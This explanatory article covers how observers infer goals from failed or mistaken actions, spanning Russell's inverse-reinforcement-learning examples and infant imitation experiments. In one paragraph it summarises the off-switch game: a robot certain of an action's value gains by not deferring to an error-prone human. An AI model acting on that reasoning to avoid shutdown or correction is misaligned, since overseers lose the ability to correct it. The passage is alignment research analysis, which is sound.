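# Inferring intended goals from failed attempts and mistaken actions

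## Why a losing chess move does not show a wish to lose

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do it constantly and hardly notice. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of watching a stranger at a cash machine. The onlooker sees a person getting money out and does not register the path of the stranger's arms and hands. Psychologists study how this ability develops in infants and how adults use it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to reproduce it, hoping that a machine could learn what people want by watching them.

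However, people often fail at what they are trying to do. They miss buses, push doors that open inward and send messages to the wrong person. An observer who assumed that every outcome was intended would conclude that they wanted these things to happen. People seldom make that mistake about one another, and even infants who have watched an adult fail at a simple task will often carry out the act the adult was attempting. The puzzle is how an observer can infer a goal from an act that failed to achieve it.

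Chess shows the difficulty clearly because the rules define success and a strong enough player can often identify the move that lost the game. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) imagines a machine watching two people play, one of whom makes a move that leads to a forced loss. A machine that assumed perfect rationality "might well conclude that the human preferred to lose". If people always choose the best means to their ends, and this player chose a move that led to defeat, then the player's goal was to lose. This reasoning is valid, so the mistake must be in the assumption of perfect rationality.

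Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) makes the same point with Go instead of chess. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost his match to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and AlphaGo could in some cases detect this. Russell argues that AlphaGo would be wrong to infer that Lee preferred to lose, and that it is reasonable to infer instead that he wanted to win but limits on his computation kept him from always finding the right move. AlphaGo's greater strength would make the mistake worse if it assumed Lee was rational, because a very strong observer would see a wish to lose in every one of his errors, most of which a weak observer would miss. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes a shorter version of the chess remark, apparently also Russell's, that one of two players usually loses, "but not on purpose".

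### Behaviour as evidence of preferences

Russell uses these examples to show a difficulty for his own approach to AI. In what he calls the standard model, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks this becomes more dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people can rarely state what they want completely and correctly. *Human Compatible* proposes three principles to replace the standard model: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as it can, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior".

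Russell gives the third principle two purposes. It ties the word "preference" to something observable, since it would probably be meaningless to say that a preference existed if it affected no choice, actual or hypothetical, that a person might make. It also lets the machine become more useful as it learns. Lee Sedol's losing move led towards defeat, but he would presumably have played something else if someone had shown him the refutation. That hypothetical choice reflects his preference, but an observer sees only the move he actually made.

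Russell's formal version of the proposal is the assistance game, which he describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A human and a robot act together, and the robot's job is to bring about what the human wants. The human knows what that is, but the robot does not, so it revises its estimate as they act. The human may also try to teach the robot, which people do not do when they are unaware of an observer. In either case, as *Human Compatible* concedes, people are imperfect and their choices do not always match their preferences, so the robot has to allow for this.

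People disagree about how much it matters to get that allowance right. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, thinks a model linking preferences to behaviour "sounds extremely hard to get completely right". He grants that it may not have to be completely right, because a machine that remains unsure of people's wishes will let them switch it off, so they could correct its mistakes as they arise. But he does not find it obvious that this is enough. His summary of a related model, the off-switch game, gives one reason for worry. In the game, a robot can take an action of uncertain worth, shut itself down, or wait and let a human decide. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is always among the best options, because the human will permit the action exactly when it is worthwhile. But a robot that is sure of the action's worth does better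 not to wait if the human errs unpredictably. A robot's assumptions about human error therefore affect how far it defers to people as well as what it infers they want.

### From a move to a goal

A *goal* is the outcome a person is trying to bring about, whether or not the act achieves it. A *reward function* represents goals formally by stating in numbers how much an agent wants each outcome. For a chess player who wants to win, a win might count as 1 and a loss as 0, and for a player who wants to lose, these values would be reversed. A *policy* is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. A *planner* is the process that turns a reward function and a set of beliefs into a policy. In a chess program, the planner is the search through moves and replies. In a person, it is whatever process leads from wanting to win to moving a piece.

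The observer sees moves, which the player's policy produces, and wants to infer the reward function. *Inverse planning* works out which goals and beliefs would have led a planner to the observed acts. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) covers machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from behaviour; the early papers are Russell (1998) and Andrew Ng and Russell (2000). Both approaches need an *error model*, an assumption about how and how often a person's acts depart from the best acts for their goal. Assuming that people never err is also an error model, and it would lead the observer to conclude from a losing move that the player wished to lose.

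Bayes' rule combines these parts. The observer starts with a prior, the probability of each goal before seeing the move, and then asks how likely each goal makes the move. For two possible goals the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the move = odds before the move × P(move | wants to win) / P(move | wants to lose)

The vertical bar reads "given that the player". The error model enters through the two probabilities on the right.

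The standard way to fill them in is to treat errors as random noise. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics, chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all the available actions gives the probabilities. The value of an action is the reward the agent can expect from it, and the number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. If two actions differ in value by 1, the agent takes the worse one 50% of the time at β = 0, 27% at β = 1, a little under 5% at β = 3, and about once in 22,000 choices at β = 10. As β grows without limit, the agent approaches perfect rationality. Only the product of β and the difference in value matters, so β has no meaning apart from the scale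 of the rewards. The formula is appealing because it makes mistakes rarer the more reward they lose, which is roughly what one expects of people who are paying attention.

### A worked example

Suppose a player can either make a quiet defensive move that keeps a won position or capture a rook, which allows checkmate in reply. For someone who wants to win, the quiet move has value 1 and the capture has value 0. For someone who wants to lose, the values are reversed. Before the move, an observer puts the odds at 99 to 1 that the player wants to win. The player takes the rook.

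If we assume perfect rationality, a player who wants to win never takes the rook. The numerator of the likelihood ratio is then zero, so once the player takes the rook, the odds that they want to win fall to zero, and we would have to conclude from one move that they want to lose. This would be true even if the prior odds that they wanted to win were a million to one, because multiplying them by zero still gives zero.

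Now suppose the observer assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 3. A player who wants to win takes the rook with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%, and a player who wants to lose takes it with probability 95.3%. The ratio is e⁻³, about 0.05. The odds that the player wants to win therefore drop from 99:1 to about 4.9:1, a probability of 83%. A second mistake of the same kind multiplies the odds by 0.05 again, which lowers the probability to 20%, and a third lowers it to about 1%. Beginners often blunder three times in a game, so this observer would soon wrongly conclude that many of them are trying to lose.

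The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as independent random errors, but real mistakes have persistent causes. Suppose half of all players, whatever their goal, look only one move ahead. They see the rook but not the mate, so for them the two values are reversed. With β = 3 for everyone, among players who want to win, the far-sighted half take the rook 4.7% of the time and the short-sighted half 95.3%, which averages to 50%. Among players who want to lose, the far-sighted half usually take the rook and the short-sighted half usually avoid it because it looks like a good move, which also averages to 50%. The ratio is 1, so the probability that the player wants to win stays at 99%.

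The even split simplifies the arithmetic, but the effect does not depend on it. If only one player in ten looks just one move ahead, the probability falls to 94% after one such blunder and then levels off at about 92%, however many more follow.

| Observer's error model | Wants to win, after one losing move | After two |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 0% |
| Boltzmann noise, β = 3 | 83% | 20% |
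| Same noise; one player in ten looks one move ahead | 94% | 92% |
| Same noise; half of players look one move ahead | 99% | 99% |

All four observers start from the same prior and see the same moves. They differ only in what they assume about error.

From the capture, the observer in the last row learns how far ahead the player probably looks, but not what the player wants. The probability that the player wants to win and looks only one move ahead rises from just under 50% to 94%. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) applies the same reasoning to records of human games, assuming that everyone wants to win and inferring the limits on their computation. These limits vary because a player is likely to think longer against a strong opponent and has less time per move in blitz chess. The numbers above are invented, so they cannot show whether any of these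 error models matches the statistics of real chess errors.

With this error model and an even split, the observer learns nothing about the goal from positions of this kind, so a player who was deliberately losing would go undetected. The observer can learn more from positions where short and long search lead to the same move. For example, even a player who plans only one move ahead will see an immediate checkmate. If a player passes it up, the probability that they want to win drops from 99% to 83% on the numbers above, as it did under plain noise.

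Russell's cash-machine example in the 80,000 Hours interview works the same way. If the customer steps back and repeats the withdrawal, an onlooker may suspect that the customer is trying to get round the withdrawal limit. If the onlooker then notices a camera, the better explanation is that the customer is an actor. The explanation changes each time because the onlooker sees something new that helps distinguish between explanations that had fitted the earlier behaviour equally well.

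Some explanations, however, always predict the same behaviour. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2020), asked how anyone could tell a person who acts perfectly on one set of preferences from a person who is "perfectly suboptimal". Behaviour provably cannot separate goals from errors without further assumptions. The example above avoids this problem only because it assumes how each kind of player chooses.

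### Where the failure comes in

Not looking far enough ahead is one of several ways to fail. Slides from a talk by Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), describe "real(ish) humans" as computationally limited, swayed by emotion and inconsistent in their preferences. An observer can usefully sort failures by where things go wrong between the goal and the outcome.

A person who walks across town to a café that closed last month has a sensible plan given what they believe, but it fails because of a *false belief*. The belief may also be about what one's own actions do, as when a guest turns the wrong tap for hot water. Shah gives an example in which a machine has to notice the belief behind a request. A person who asks for coffee probably assumes that a nearby shop sells it at a reasonable price. If no shop does, a sensible assistant asks what to do next instead of walking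 hundreds of miles to get it. Errors caused by a false belief recur until the belief changes, so they do not average out as noise would.

In *too little planning*, by contrast, the person has all the facts but fails to put them together. For example, a shopper buys ice cream and then runs an hour of errands with it in the bag. *Human Compatible* uses a calculation to show that everyone has this failing. Russell estimates that a human life involves about twenty trillion motor-control choices. He calculates that even a computer at the limits of physics, a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest existing machine, could spend a year listing every possible sequence of English words and get only as far as sequences of eleven words. People cope by committing to a task and considering only the choices within it. Someone halfway through typing a sentence does not consider burning down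 the house for the insurance money, so an observer would be wrong to infer that they had weighed arson and rejected it.

Everyone falls short of perfect choice nearly all the time, and a talk in Edge's *Humans* argues that the classical notion of rationality is a poor criterion for judging human behaviour. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) holds that inferring people's preferences requires attributing certain failures to cognitive limits, and suggests deriving some of those limits from the resources of the human brain. It also reports that no satisfactory axiomatic theory of rational thinking under such limits exists, which makes the classical criterion hard to replace.

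A *slip* is an act that the person did not mean to perform. Someone making breakfast pours orange juice into the coffee, or an online chess player lets go of the mouse one square too early. In both cases, the person's belief and plan were sound. The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random noise, but it fits slips only loosely. In the formula, worse mistakes are less likely, whereas the chance of dropping a piece on the wrong square depends mostly on which squares are next to the right one.

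In other cases the person has a *confused goal*. They may be unsure or wrong about what they would like, or their goals may conflict or change with mood. Russell says in *Human Compatible* that he does not know whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage. He also imagines a woman, Harriet, who is so sure she would hate durian that she avoids it, until someone slips a piece into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. Her avoidance accurately reflected what she thought she wanted but not what she would enjoy. When an angry Harriet slaps a stubborn ten-year-old and immediately regrets it, Russell thinks a robot should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, not to a taste for cruelty. He adds that the anger is also informative, because if Harriet is furious about unfinished homework, she evidently cares how the child does at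 school.

The last source is an *obstacle or lack of skill*. For example, a commuter runs for the bus but the doors close, or a cook cannot get the lid off a jar. The person's beliefs, plan and goal may all be sound, and the act may have been the best one available. An observer who assumes the person is perfectly rational can still infer the goal correctly in these cases, if the observer knows what the person is able to do and looks at the attempt instead of the result.

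A single act rarely shows which kind of error caused it. The player who took the rook may have misremembered a line from an opening book, stopped calculating too soon or picked up the wrong piece. The player's later behavior reveals more. A player who let go of the piece by accident will usually want to take the move back at once, while one who trusts a faulty line will play it again in later games.

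*Human Compatible* suggests that observers can manage this sorting, because people already do. A child can reason that if she wanted something, she would act as her mother is acting, so her mother must want it. She uses her own mind as a model of her mother's and needs no theory of how either works. Russell wrote in 2019 that machines lack this advantage, because they can easily simulate other machines but not people. He proposed that researchers study the major ways people depart from rationality and work out how to learn preferences from behaviour that shows each one.

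Some apparent errors are deliberate. A parent playing a six-year-old may leave the queen where the child can take it, because the parent wants the child to be happy and losing the game is a means to that. Inferring a wish to lose from a losing move, which sounded absurd about Lee Sedol, is correct here, at least as far as the game goes. An observer who knows who is playing should start from a different prior. If the observer starts with even odds that the parent wants to win and assumes Boltzmann noise at β = 3, one losing move correctly lowers that probability to about 5%. An observer convinced that half of all parents look only one move ahead would still be at 50%.

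## Experiments with infants who watch an adult fail

An 18-month-old cannot say what she thinks an adult was trying to do. In the early 1990s, most tests of how children understand other minds relied on spoken answers, which made them hard to use with children under about two and a half. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff avoided this problem in *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995) by using toddlers' readiness to copy adults. In his *failed-attempt procedure*, an infant watches an adult try and fail to do something with an object, and is then given the object. Infants who copy only what they saw will repeat the failure, but those who have worked out what the adult wanted may carry out the intended act, although nobody has shown it to them.

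### Five unfamiliar toys

Meltzoff tested forty infants, all within a week of 18 months old, with five toys built in his laboratory so that no infant could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell made of two wooden cubes, whose connecting tubes fitted so snugly that it took a hard pull to separate them. Another was a box with a recessed button that set off a buzzer when pressed with a stick. The others were a nylon loop that could hang on a prong, a string of beads that fitted into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that went over a short wooden post.

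Ten infants, chosen at random, saw an experimenter perform the whole act with each toy three times. Another ten saw him try each act three times and fail. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell. The stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He let go of the loop just before it reached the prong, and the beads fell outside the cylinder. He gave no sign, in words or expression, that anything had gone wrong.

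The remaining twenty infants were controls, because toddlers might pull a dumbbell apart without prompting, or take more interest in a toy that an adult has just handled. Ten received the toys with no demonstration. The other ten watched the experimenter handle each toy for as long as in the demonstrations but do something unrelated with it, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards or sliding the loop along the top of the screen that held the prong. Every infant then had 20 seconds with each toy. A scorer who did not know what each infant had seen watched the recordings and counted the *target acts*, which were the acts the experimenter had completed or attempted in the demonstrations.

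| Toy | No demonstration | Unrelated handling | Failed attempts | Complete act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Box and stick | 40% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Loop and prong | 10% | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| Beads and cylinder | 30% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Square and post | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| All five | 24% | 20% | 80% | 76% |

Infants who had seen only failures produced 4.0 of the five target acts on average, and infants who had seen the complete acts produced 3.8. The two control groups averaged 1.2 and 1.0. Infants in every group had trouble with the square, apparently because fitting its hole over the post took a lot of dexterity.

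The infants do not seem to have found the target acts by trial and error. Meltzoff searched the recordings for signs of it and found none, and infants who had watched failures took about five seconds to produce a target act, compared with four for those who had watched successes. They also did not need practice. With the first toy, eight of the ten infants in each demonstration group produced the target act, compared with five of the twenty controls.

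The infants could also have copied the misses. Nine of the ten who saw the unrelated handling copied at least one of those pointless acts, and on average they copied 2.6 of the five. Toddlers of this age will evidently imitate an adult who slides a loop along a screen for no reason, but when the adult dropped the loop beside a prong, they hung it on the prong.

Meltzoff varied the direction of the misses so that infants could not work out the target by extrapolating from the adult's movements, as they do when they look ahead along the path of a moving object. After seeing a stick land to the left, to the right and too high, an infant who extrapolated might expect it to land too low next. The scatter is also good evidence of a goal, because a clumsy person trying to hang a loop on a prong would release it near the prong every time, while someone who only wanted to drop it on the table would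 have no reason to. However, misses on several sides of a target also show where the target is, so an infant might be drawn to the spot in the middle without considering what the adult wanted.

### The same movements made by a machine

To test whether infants could infer the goal from the movements alone, Meltzoff showed the dumbbell to another sixty 18-month-olds. Half watched a woman pull at it and lose her grip. The other half watched a small box with two upright mechanical arms, which a hidden experimenter worked from behind. Pincers at the ends of the arms held the dumbbell's cubes, moved outwards and slid off, and springs closed the pincers as they came free, much as fingers would.

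After watching the woman, 60% of the infants pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% after watching the machine. Fear of the machine is unlikely to explain the difference, because the infants looked at both displays more than 98% of the time and none of them fussed or turned to a parent for reassurance. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not things, in terms of goals.

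The 10% who pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the machine is no higher than the 20% who did so without any demonstration, which suggests that infants learned nothing from the machine about what to do with the toy. However, the comparison covers only one of the five toys, and a hand differs from a pincer in more ways than belonging to someone with a goal. For example, infants see hands pull at things every day, but they had never seen this apparatus. The measure of attention also counted looking anywhere at the display, so infants fascinated by the machine's arms may have noticed less about the toy.

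Later experiments also suggest that infants don't attribute goals only to people. In *Inferring the Goals of a Non-Human Agent* (2001), Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn obtained Meltzoff's result with 15-month-olds using a non-human agent. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, 40% of infants moved the agent past a barrier blocking its way to its goal at least once, compared with 23% in a control condition. If these results are right, infants attribute goals to anything that behaves enough like an agent, and Meltzoff's machine didn't behave enough like one.

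### When the ability appears

Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, repeated the procedure with infants of 12 and 18 months. The 18-month-olds behaved much like Meltzoff's, producing 72% of the target acts after seeing failed attempts and 84% after seeing complete ones. The 12-month-olds seldom completed an act after seeing the adult fail at it.

This does not necessarily mean that infants begin to understand goals between 12 and 18 months, because the task demands more than understanding a goal. As Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) point out in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, the infant also has to imagine a result she has never seen and then bring it about. A 12-month-old might know that the adult is after something but be unable to work out what.

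*Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, 2005) supports this reading with an experiment in which infants did not have to imagine an unseen outcome. An adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat with sound effects. In one condition the mouse ended up in a toy house, and in the other it stopped at the same place but there was no house. Infants of both ages usually just put the mouse in the house when there was one, leaving out the hopping and the noises, but copied how the mouse had moved when there was no house. The 12-month-olds therefore treated the same hop as a means of reaching the house in one condition and as the goal itself in the other.

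Meltzoff expected infants to recognise a wider range of goals as they get older, starting with simple body movements, then acts on objects, and then the use of one object on another. Pressing a button with a stick is in the last group, and infants' own grasp of tools changes sharply between about 15 and 18 months. His 18-month-olds had no particular trouble with this task, since 90% of them pressed the button after seeing the experimenter miss it three times.

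### Reading the adult or learning about the toy

This interpretation assumes that infants who complete an adult's failed act have inferred something about the adult. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, suggested that the infants may have learnt only about the toy. Seeing a loop repeatedly fall beside a prong makes it fairly obvious that loops can hang on prongs, whatever the adult intends.

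They considered two such processes, both familiar from research on how animals learn from one another. In *emulation learning*, an observer learns what can happen to an object without learning the other's action or even their goal. In *stimulus enhancement*, the other's behaviour draws the observer's attention to a particular part of an object, and the observer learns the rest by handling it. Meltzoff's controls did not fully exclude either process. For instance, the adult put the beads down ten centimetres from the cylinder in the unrelated handling, but touched them to its rim in the failed attempts.

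Huang and colleagues built copies of the five toys and added two new displays. To test emulation learning, the experimenter showed the toy in its starting state, put up a cardboard screen, performed the act behind it and removed the screen to reveal the result, such as the loop hanging on the prong. The infant never saw him touch the toy. With the box and stick, the infant only heard the buzzer. To test stimulus enhancement, he picked up the relevant part, held it still about a centimetre from where it would have to go, and put it back after ten seconds, so these infants saw neither a success nor a failure.

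When scoring the recordings, they counted every target act within 20 seconds, as Meltzoff had done, but also noted whether the target act was the first thing the infant did. Ten infants saw each display in each experiment. The average age was 19 months in one experiment and 17 months in the other.

| Display | Target acts within 20 seconds, 19 months | As first action, 19 months | Target acts within 20 seconds, 17 months | As first action, 17 months |
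|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete act | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Result only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% | 28% |
| Unrelated handling | 25% | 12% | not tested | not tested |

Neither experiment found a reliable difference between infants who watched failed attempts and those who saw only the result or the parts held close together. Infants who saw the complete act differed from the others only in their first actions. Huang and colleagues argued that infants who had inferred the experimenter's goal should have pursued it immediately. Most did something else first, and may have discovered what the toy could do by playing with it. On this view, the object-based explanation is simpler because it requires infants to represent only the toys' properties, whereas inferring an intention requires them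 to represent the adult's movements and a state of mind behind them.

They concluded only that success in this procedure does not prove that toddlers read intentions, and they seem to be right about that. They did not deny that toddlers do so in everyday life, where voices and faces help.

Huang and colleagues' evidence that infants rely on the toys alone is more doubtful. With ten infants in a group, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The averages and spreads they report for the 19-month-olds give a 95% interval of about −19 to +31 percentage points for the advantage of failed attempts over the result-only display, and an advantage of 31 points would be large. The result-only group also did not differ reliably from the infants who saw unrelated handling, whereas the failed-attempt group did.

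The new displays are also hard to interpret. Infants who have seen the loop hanging on the prong already know the end result, which infants in the failed-attempt group must work out. If both groups hang up the loop about half the time, they may be doing so for different reasons. An adult who holds a loop a centimetre from a prong for ten seconds also looks very much like someone about to hang it up. Huang and colleagues showed this display only once per toy so that it would not look like repeated trying, but an infant who was good at inferring goals might well have inferred one anyway.

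Meltzoff's machine experiment is also hard to explain if the toy's movements were enough to suggest its use, because the pincers should then have worked about as well as the hand. The researchers who favor this explanation did not repeat that comparison. Meltzoff also reported that when infants' own hands slipped off the dumbbell, they immediately pulled harder and stopped only once it had come apart. The infants clearly had a goal of their own by then, though this does not establish where they got it.

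Meltzoff's finding that infants completed the acts as readily after failures as after successes also needs qualifying. Bellagamba and Tomasello's figures were 72% after failures and 84% after successes, and in the London experiments the gap was more than 20 points each time, although it was not statistically reliable. Huang and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to stricter scoring, which counted near misses separately. Their infants also varied more in age than Meltzoff's, who were all within a few days of 18 months. The ages of the 17-month-olds had a standard deviation of 1.6 months, so some were probably no more than 15 months old. Even so, toddlers appear to learn more from seeing an act completed than from seeing it attempted.

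Huang and colleagues argued that infants who reproduce intended acts should have copied the experimenter's unrelated handling of the toys, since that was deliberate and successful. Their infants did so in only about 10% of trials, counting the first two actions with each toy, compared with about half in Meltzoff's study. The difference remains unexplained, though part of it may be because Meltzoff counted anything within 20 seconds. It matters for his argument, which relies on toddlers being willing to copy pointless acts.

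### Accidents and obstacles

Researchers can also test whether infants respond only to what a toy can do by keeping the object and the result the same and changing only the adult's reason for acting. If they do, the reason should make no difference to their response.

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, showed twenty infants an adult performing two successive actions on an object, followed by an interesting result. The adult said "There!" to mark an action as intentional and "Woops!" to mark it as accidental. When the infants had a chance to produce the result themselves, they copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones. Meltzoff's infants had to supply an act they had not seen, whereas these infants had to leave out one they had seen. The toy could do the same things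 in either case, so learning about the toy cannot explain the difference, but the words might. A toddler who has often heard "woops" when a drink is spilt could have learnt to avoid whatever the word accompanies, without any idea of what the speaker meant to do.

In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király had an adult switch on a light by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. Some 14-month-olds saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while she held a blanket around her shoulders. A week later, 69% of the first group used their own heads, compared with 21% of the second. An adult whose hands are occupied has to use her head, so an infant with free hands can ignore that part, but if her hands are free, she presumably has some reason for using her head, and the infant has reason to copy her.

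Inferring a goal is fairly demanding when the infant has to take account of what the adult was able to do. Schwier and colleagues tested this in 32 infants aged 12 months, using a toy dog and a cardboard house. An adult walked the dog up a path to the front door, moved it briefly towards the door twice, backed it away and made it jump down the chimney. Half the infants saw this with the door shut, and half with the door wide open. The door was open for all of them when their turn came. Of the infants who had seen it open during the demonstration, 81% put the dog down the chimney at least once, compared with 44% of those who had seen it shut.

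The effect came almost entirely from the second of two trials, as the groups did not differ reliably on the first. Infants who used both routes in the same trial always tried the door first, so even those who copied the adult in using the chimney were still aware of the easier way in. Schwier and colleagues concluded that 12-month-olds understand something of why people choose one plan over another. Another fifteen infants dropped out because they were fussy or uninterested, which is common in such studies but leaves a small and perhaps unusually patient sample.

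The head-touch experiment has faced stronger challenges. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first reproduced it with 14-month-olds. They found that 71% of infants used their heads when the adult's hands were free, and 29% did when her hands were occupied. But they noted that an adult tightly wrapped in a blanket is a strange sight, so the infants may have been looking at the blanket and missed what she did with her head.

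To test this, Beisert and colleagues had the adult in another group wrap herself in the blanket at the start of the five-minute warm-up and play ball with the infant by kicking. These infants had ample evidence that she was not using her hands. If they were reasoning about obstacles, few should have copied the head touch, but 73% did. The blanket seems to have stopped distracting them once it was familiar. The researchers also tried the opposite manipulation, leaving the adult's hands free and placing two red smiley faces on the table. The rate of head touches fell to 53%, which was in the predicted direction but not reliably below the usual rate for free hands.

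Paulus and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, that infants copy an action more readily when it matches one that their own bodies can perform. Infants who bend down to touch a lamp with their heads steady themselves with their hands on the table, which is also where the adult's hands are in the hands-free condition. Paulus and colleagues found many head touches when the adult's hands rested on two balls on the table and few when she held her hands in the air. The blanket experiment is hard to reconcile with this account too, because infants copied the wrapped-up adult once she was familiar, even though her hands were not on the table. Beisert and colleagues suggest that raised hands are another distraction.

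Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found that covering the adult's hands made no reliable difference, unlike in the original experiment. They tested 30 infants in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care. Half of the infants in the laboratory and 42% of the others imitated the head touch after a delay, compared with 5% of infants who had not seen it. The adult did not pretend to be cold, so infants may not have understood the blanket as a reason for keeping her hands where they were. The laboratory experiment also had only ten infants in the hands-visible group. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but it suggests that the effect depends on details of the adult's performance.

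The finding that infants imitate the odd act from memory has held up well. Several laboratories, though not all, have replicated the difference between free and occupied hands. The claim that this difference comes from reasoning about obstacles is less well supported, and the chimney experiment, in which nobody wore a blanket, now looks like better evidence for that claim.

### Unwilling, unable and in need of help

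In *Unwilling versus Unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) tested infants without relying on imitation. An adult handed toys to infants but occasionally failed to give them one. Sometimes she was unwilling, and teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself, and sometimes she was unable, for example because she dropped it. The infants went without the toy in both cases, but those aged 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience with the unwilling adult, by reaching or looking away. Six-month-olds did not distinguish the two.

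Nine-month-olds who react this way are responding to a failed attempt well before the age at which infants succeeded in Bellagamba and Tomasello's task. This fits the suggestion that 12-month-olds find it harder to imagine and produce the missing result than to see that an adult is trying. The toy's affordances, or what one can do with it, do not help to explain the infants' impatience. The remaining possibility is that teasing and fumbling look different, and that infants have learnt from experience that a toy is likely to arrive after fumbling but not after teasing.

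Toddlers also help when other people fail. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 toddlers aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult had trouble. In one, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. In the matching control, he threw the peg down on purpose and did not reach for it. Twenty-two of the toddlers helped at least once, and in six of the ten situations they helped more often than in the control.

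The control, in which the adult throws the peg down on purpose, is important because toddlers like handing things to people. The peg ends up on the floor either way, so a child who returns only the dropped one has used the adult's behaviour to tell an unwanted outcome from a wanted one. She has also helped him instead of playing with the peg herself. But the adult reaches for the dropped peg, and that may be the only cue she needs. In that case she has still recognised what he wants, though more from the reach than from the failure.

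### How well the findings have held up

Studies with a live adult have replicated the central finding that 18-month-olds often complete acts they have only seen someone try and fail to do. In *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation*, Bellagamba, Laghi and colleagues (2012) showed the failed attempts on video to children of 18 and 24 months, who did not often complete them. Children who shared more of their attention with the experimenter while watching tended to do better. Toddlers may learn less from screens generally, so the result does not necessarily count against their grasp of goals. It does mean that the effect depends on circumstances that the basic goal-based account leaves out.

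Most of the experiments are small. Meltzoff's main comparison and both of the London experiments had ten infants in each group, and the machine experiment, with thirty, is large for this literature. A single laboratory testing groups this small will sometimes get false positives and will often miss real effects.

Researchers have pooled data on related questions. Liu and Almeida, in *Knowing before doing*, combined experiments on how infants who cannot yet reach for objects understand actions. Those infants are much younger than the ones in the failed-attempt experiments. *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, a meta-analysis of 336 effect sizes, examined the claim that newborns copy facial expressions and other movements. It found a positive effect overall, but the results varied greatly between studies. None of thirteen methodological features explained the variation, but the researchers' affiliation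 predicted it. Either a few laboratories are better at eliciting a real effect, or newborns do not imitate and flexible choices in analysis produced the positive average.

This bears more on Meltzoff's explanation of how the ability develops than on his finding itself. He took imitation by newborns as a sign that infants are born with a basic sense of what a person is and build their understanding of goals on it. If newborns do not imitate, 18-month-olds might still recognise a failed attempt, but they would have developed that ability in another way.

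### What the infant's act leaves open

The failed-attempt procedure shows which act an infant produces, and comparison groups show which displays make that act more likely, but neither reveals the inference that led to the act. Meltzoff distinguished the end state of a physical pattern (the dumbbell in two pieces) from the goal of an act and from an intention in the adult's mind that causes the act. He thought his results showed more than sensitivity to end states, but he could not say whether infants attributed intentions to the adult. A toddler may see pulling as something people do to get things apart without supposing that the person pulling has any mental state.

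The toys make the problem worse, because each has one obviously satisfying use. Without any demonstration, 30% of Meltzoff's infants put the beads in the cylinder. A toddler who already half expects beads to go into cups needs very little evidence from the adult, and her act looks the same whether it came mostly from that expectation or from what she saw him try to do. She may also be playing a game of her own that watching him suggested, rather than pursuing his goal.

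Testing infants with a toy that has two equally attractive uses would help distinguish some of these possibilities. Suppose an adult fails at one use in front of half the infants and at the other use in front of the rest. Infants who had learnt only what the toy can do should choose between the uses at random, while those who had inferred the adult's goal should complete the act he attempted. Both failures would have to draw attention to the same parts of the toy, because otherwise stimulus enhancement could also lead infants to complete the attempted act. Pulling and pushing at the two ends of a single object would nearly meet this condition.

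The adults in these experiments also fail for only a few reasons. They slip, lack the skill or meet an obstacle. None of them acts on a false belief, for example by trying to pull apart a dumbbell that is really a single piece of wood, or by searching for a peg in a basket that somebody has emptied. An infant could therefore succeed at every task without knowing that people have beliefs, and Meltzoff thought that 18-month-olds might do so.

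## Adults' judgements of other people's goals and false beliefs

Unlike infants, adults can report how sure they are about someone's goal. An adult watching a figure cross a room can rate how likely it is to be heading for the window. Researchers can compare these ratings with those from a mathematical model, which is a stricter test than seeing whether an infant pulls a dumbbell apart. They can also ask adults what the figure believes, which the failed-attempt procedure never required infants to consider.

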